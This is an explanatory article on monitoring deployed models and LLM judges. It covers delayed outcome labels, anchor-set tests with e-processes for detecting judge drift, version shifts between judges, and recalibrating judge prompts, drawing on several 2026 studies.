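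The 2023 study compared several tests in simulations of a readmission model. A test that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the tests that accounted for treatment, Feng and colleagues got the best results from one that checks for overconfident predictions among patients who received each treatment and needs no inverse weights. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

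Researchers call a model's influence on its own outcomes performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, lists a method, CB-PDD, for detecting whether the model or something else caused a shift. A random holdout is simpler for a support desk. The company records every intervention and leaves a known share of low-scoring tickets, chosen at random, to the assistant, as in the audit.

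### Comparing cohorts at the same age

Both of Feng's studies treat outcomes as available immediately, and PPRM assumes that each label arrives at the step it belongs to. At the support desk, a ticket that fails may reopen on day 2 or day 29. So in a recent cohort (the tickets from one week, for example), only the fast failures are known. In the table, each cohort has 1,000 tickets from different customers.

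| Cohort | Reopened by day 7 | Reopened by day 14 | Reopened by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 150 | 240 | 300 |
| Latest | 190 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

At the same age, the latest cohort has 190 reopened tickets and the older one had 150, so the latest cohort is doing worse, with a z of 2.4. Comparing the current totals, 190 and 300, would wrongly suggest that the assistant has improved, because the older cohort's tickets have had more time to be reopened. Dropping the tickets that are still closed would make the latest cohort look worse than it is, because only reopened tickets would remain and its solve rate would be zero.

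The same rule applies to the calibration gap. The scores predict the 30-day outcome, so a seven-day-old cohort always seems to have a higher solve rate than predicted. If the mean score is 0.70 in both cohorts, the day-7 gap is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15 for the older cohort and 0.70 − 0.81 = −0.11 for the latest. Neither gap measures the reward model's bias, but the rise of 0.04 is an early sign that the model has started to overestimate.

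If failures keep arriving at the same pace, the latest cohort will have about 190 × 300/150 = 380 reopened tickets by day 30. This forecast uses the day-7 result as a short-term surrogate, which can be misleading. For example, an easier reopening button could bring customers back sooner without increasing the total, making the forecast too high. To detect this, the company needs to record the day each ticket reopened and compare the forecast with the final count at day 30.

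## When the judge that supplies the outcome labels changes

The support company could avoid the 30-day wait by having a strong judge read each conversation and decide at once whether the assistant solved the problem. If the company then checks its reward model against the judge's labels, the calibration gap it measures is the sum of two gaps:

mean score − mean judge label = (mean score − mean true outcome) + (mean true outcome − mean judge label)

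If the measured gap rises by 0.12, we can't tell from the judge's labels alone which bracket has grown. A change in the assistant or the reward model could increase the first, and a stricter judge would increase the second. A fall in agreement between the reward model and the judge is ambiguous in the same way.

### A changed judge and a fixed judge with new items

The term "judge drift" is used for two problems that need different checks. Li uses it for a change in the judge itself, such as a new model version or scoring prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the items have changed.

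| What happened | Judge's agreement with people on fixed items | Judge's agreement with people on newly labelled items |
|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Usually moves | Usually moves |
| New kinds of item arrived, same judge | Stays the same | Can move |
| People's standards changed, same judge | Stays the same | Moves |

### Li's anchor test

An anchor set is a collection of fixed items with fixed human labels, which a company re-scores to see whether its judge has changed. Li adds one to a system in which a cheap judge scores every item, a strong judge scores a random sample, and a main test based on e-processes looks for a fall in quality. The anchor test works as follows:

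1. Before monitoring starts, set aside k items with human labels, and keep them out of the main test's calibration.
2. Have the strong judge score all of them.
3. During monitoring, at a steady rate such as once every five items, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
4. With scores and labels between 0 and 1, compute g = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2. The average g from step 2 is the baseline b.
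5. For each rubric (a quality such as helpfulness), run two e-processes. One multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(b − g), which grows if the judge has become harsher. The other uses 1 + λ(g − b), which grows if the judge has become more lenient.
6. Raise an alarm when any of them reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of rubrics and α the permitted false alarm rate. With five rubrics and α = 10%, the threshold is 100.

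The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because the baseline absorbs any constant disagreement.

A change in the judge can also set off the main test, since that test uses the same judge's scores. Li therefore compares when the two alarms go off, using a guard window of W items, and gives one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| None | Neither test raises an alarm |
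| Judge | The anchor test raises an alarm no later than W items after any main alarm |
| System (the product) | The main test raises an alarm, and the anchor test has raised none by W items later |

In one run, the anchor alarm came at item 735 and the main alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was "judge". A wider window gives the anchor test more time to raise an alarm after the main test does, but it also delays every verdict that the product is at fault.

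### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the rule on HelpSteer2, a public set of AI assistants' answers with human ratings, and then, without re-tuning, on TL;DR, a public set of rated summaries. Each run had 1,200 items and 200 anchors, with a change at item 300 and one anchor score per five items.

Li changed the judge in two ways. The first was to replace Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on most rubrics. The second was to keep Gemini 3.1 Pro but prompt it to be stricter, which lowered average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summary rubrics. The product also got worse in half of the runs with the stricter prompt.

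| What changed | Correct result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | Judge change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | Verdict "judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | Verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Li reports the strict-prompt result on summaries as 240 of 240 in the text, but the accompanying table has only 120 runs. The 60 of 60 result probably includes two alarms that came before the change, since Li's comparison with other methods appears to leave out early alarms and gives a detection rate of 97%.

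The lenient model is an easy case for attribution. The main test detects only falls in quality, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it. The strict prompt is a fairer test, and its results depended on the guard window W. On HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with W = 50 and in 10 of 120 with W = 300.

The 110 correct verdicts include 53 runs in which the product had also deteriorated. The verdict in those runs is still "judge" by design, because the main test's labels are no longer trustworthy. A company that took this verdict to mean the product was fine would miss a real decline, so it has to check the product again once it has a reliable judge.

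The anchor test also has to be fast enough to keep up with the main test. Li simulated a much harsher judge with W = 50. With 200 anchors and one anchor score per five items, the rule never wrongly attributed the change to the product. With 50 anchors and one score per 20 items, it did so in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs, because the main test usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test. A company that increases the sampling for its main test therefore needs to score anchors more often too.

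Li ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the e-processes. The z-test's false alarm rate on summaries was 67%. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, had a false alarm rate of 8% after calibration on 60 drift-free streams, but it detected the lenient model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs.

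These results are good evidence that the method works as designed, but weaker evidence about judge changes in general. Li made both changes deliberately. The runs replay stored scores in different orders, so all 60 runs with the lenient model test the same change of judge.

### Drift confined to one topic

Li's main test keeps a separate e-process for each combination of rubric and topic. When Li lowered helpfulness slightly for creative-writing requests only, a test that pooled all topics never detected the change, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate tests detected it in only 2% of runs at 10%, half of the runs at 20%, and 72% at 30%.

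Pooling topics can hide such a fall. If quality falls by 0.24 in only one of six equally common topics, the overall mean falls by 0.04. Li's per-topic tests allow falls of up to 0.05, and a pooled test with the same tolerance would miss this fall no matter how many labels it used.

The anchor test pools topics because Li expects most judge changes to affect all of them. A change that made the judge stricter only on coding questions would be harder to detect. Testing each topic separately would leave about 33 of the 200 anchors per topic and require a higher threshold.

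### What fixed anchors can and can't show

Li claims that only the judge can change the distribution of g on the anchors, because g depends on the item, its human label and the judge's score, and the items and labels never change. This is correct if "judge" covers everything that produces the score, including the prompt, the provider's settings and the code that extracts the number from the reply. A bug in the company's own software can therefore cause a "judge" verdict.

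A judge can change without moving its average gap. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. In an anchor set with 28% weak proposals and the rest split evenly between middle and strong ones, these shifts would cancel in the average.

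A shift in the average score can also be misleading. Mistral-Small 3.2 was 0.45 standard deviations more lenient than version 3.1, and it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Subtracting the difference would still leave it almost useless for choosing between proposals. Zhang and Yang recommend running checks on the anchors in a fixed order. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the company shouldn't use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than repeated scoring by one version would explain, the company should re-score its items or keep the old judge. It should correct the average only if neither has happened. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds partly after seeing their data, so the order of the checks is more useful than the exact cut-offs.

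Anchors can also misstate how much a change in the judge affects other items. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about whether a proposal passed the threshold for 12.5% of the 48 anchors, but for 33% of a larger pool. Anchors provide no evidence about new kinds of item. If the support company launches a product that no anchor covers, a judge that mislabels every ticket about it will still match its baseline on the anchors.

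Fixed human labels also go out of date when people change their minds. Suppose the company decides that a temporary workaround no longer counts as a solution. If the judge keeps accepting workarounds, its labels on the anchors won't change, so there will be no alarm even though many of its labels are now wrong. If the company corrects the judge's prompt, the judge will disagree with the old human labels and the verdict will be "judge", even though the judge's labels have improved. Li therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

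### Memorised anchors and small sets

Both of Li's datasets are public, so a later judge may have trained on the anchors and even on their human ratings. It could then agree with people better on the anchors than on new items, which would hide a decline. Zhang and Yang found indirect evidence of this risk. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals. But those proposals were also older and more highly rated, so recognition may not explain the larger difference.

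The support company can reduce the risk by using its own tickets as anchors and replacing some of them each quarter. It should also compare how well the judge agrees with people on old anchors and on newly labelled tickets of the same kind. Better agreement on the old anchors is a warning sign that the judge may have memorised them. Tuning the judge's prompt on the anchors would have the same effect.

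Scoring the same anchors repeatedly doesn't reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of them. Suppose a new version of the judge changes ticket scores by amounts that have a standard deviation of 0.2 across tickets. With 200 anchors, the estimated average change across all tickets has a margin of error of about ±0.03, however many times the judge scores each anchor.

Repeatedly scoring the same anchors can cause a false alarm. In Li's simulations, an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same stored score, so the baseline is exact. Suppose instead that a judge's repeated scores for one ticket have a standard deviation of 0.1. One pass through 200 anchors then gives a baseline with a typical error of 0.007. An e-process accumulates evidence indefinitely, so it will eventually detect this error and raise an alarm. If the gaps between judge and human labels have a standard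 deviation of 0.25, that takes about 11,500 anchor scores, or less than nine months at one score per five tickets. Averaging several passes for the baseline delays the false alarm, and ignoring differences below a small margin can prevent it.

Large changes in a judge's scoring can be detected easily with few anchors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays, including five pairs of older and newer models. Switching to the newer model changed the average score in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring 20 fixed anchor essays with both versions detected four of these changes with at least 86% probability, but the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

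### Weekly human review at Netflix

A company needs new human labels to find out whether a fixed judge still suits current items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collected such labels for judges that approve short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, people rated about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The sample included explanations that the judges had passed without revision, passed after revision, or permanently rejected. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided its label.

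Three statistics measured agreement with the majority: the share of bad explanations that the judge rejected, the share of good ones that it passed, and the share of bad ones that it rejected for the right reason. Each rater got the same statistics, and the judge had to satisfy

judge's result ≥ mean of the raters' results − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of bad explanations, the judge must catch at least 80%. Raters disagree more about hard cases, so this limit adapts to the difficulty of the week's sample. But if the raters catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the limit falls to 50%, and a judge that misses half of the bad explanations triggers no alert. Ambiguous guidelines or a careless rater could therefore hide a real decline in the judge's performance. A fixed minimum alongside the adaptive limit would prevent this.

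During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judges stayed within the limit on every statistic, including on new titles. No alert triggered the automatic re-tuning, so the test doesn't show whether it works in live use.

Reading the samples revealed problems that did not show up in the agreement statistics. Some borderline explanations passed or failed depending on how confidently they were worded. Some compared stand-up specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurred, experts at Netflix revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. Agreement can stay high through such a revision because the human labels and the judge's labels change together, but both then reflect a different standard.

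Kong and colleagues also suggest that a lasting fall in the first-draft pass rate points to the model writing the explanations, not to judge drift. A stricter judge would produce the same fall, so this sign should be checked with an anchor test.

### Recalibrating a judge after the items change

Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps, which collects human scores and uses them to rewrite the judge's prompt. They tested it on chatbot conversations from online shops, with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 as judges and 500 items per run. After item 214, they abruptly changed the distribution of human scores. PromptOps could rewrite the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so each run had up to seven versions of the judge.

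The table shows the judge's average error compared with that of the original prompt, for one of three types of stream. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Items | GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten scoring rubric | Gemma 4, added rules and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 55% lower | 53% lower |
| 215–265, just after the shift | 78% higher | 29% lower |
| 266–417, after the next rewrite | 106% higher | 47% lower |
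| 418–500, after the last rewrite | 36% lower | 52% lower |

The rewritten GPT-5.4-nano prompt did much better than the original on the old items and much worse on the new ones, which suggests that it had become too specialised. The next rewrite did not help, probably in part because PromptOps chose among candidate prompts using the previous batch of labels, and at item 265 that batch came entirely from before the shift. After the last rewrite, all 12 combinations of judge and method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested had lower errors than the original prompt, but most had a smaller advantage than before the shift.

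Rewriting the prompt when errors rose, instead of on a schedule, usually helped. In another type of stream, one GPT-5.4-nano set-up had an average error of 0.53 points on a five-point scale with scheduled rewrites, and 0.47 when any 20 recent labels with an average error of 0.4 or more triggered a rewrite. But every human score arrived immediately and counted as correct. The original prompt also covered only bias, while the human score apparently averaged ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the score measured.

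### A new version needs its own history

Rewriting a judge's prompt makes it a different measuring instrument, even if the model stays the same. Joining its new scores to the old ones can create a false trend. In Sunkavalli's data, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make equally good essays seem 133 points worse, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of human scores.

Adding 133 points to the new scores would correct the average but not the individual scores. Two items with the same old score can get different new scores, so no formula based only on the old score can convert both correctly. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, Zhang and Yang found that a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

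Accumulated evidence can't carry over either. The anchor baseline describes the old judge, so the company has to compute a new baseline and restart the e-processes with a wealth of 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company has to divide its permitted false-alarm rate among the judge versions. Limits of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on would keep the total below 10%.

To compare periods, the company can re-score a random sample of old tickets with the new judge, or calibrate each version against human labels. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays, the false decline of 133 points disappeared on average, though the error in a single calibration had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Calibrating each version against human labels is better than linking it to the previous version, because errors accumulate with each link. Six links with independent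 errors of this size would have a combined standard deviation of about 16 points.

The company can link two versions of the judge by having both score the same items, but only while the old version is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider blocked access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model. The company should therefore save the tickets, the judge's full replies and the human labels, along with the versions of the model, prompt and guidelines behind each label. If the guidelines change, people also need to relabel a sample of old tickets, because re-scoring them with the new judge would leave human labels that follow the old guidelines.
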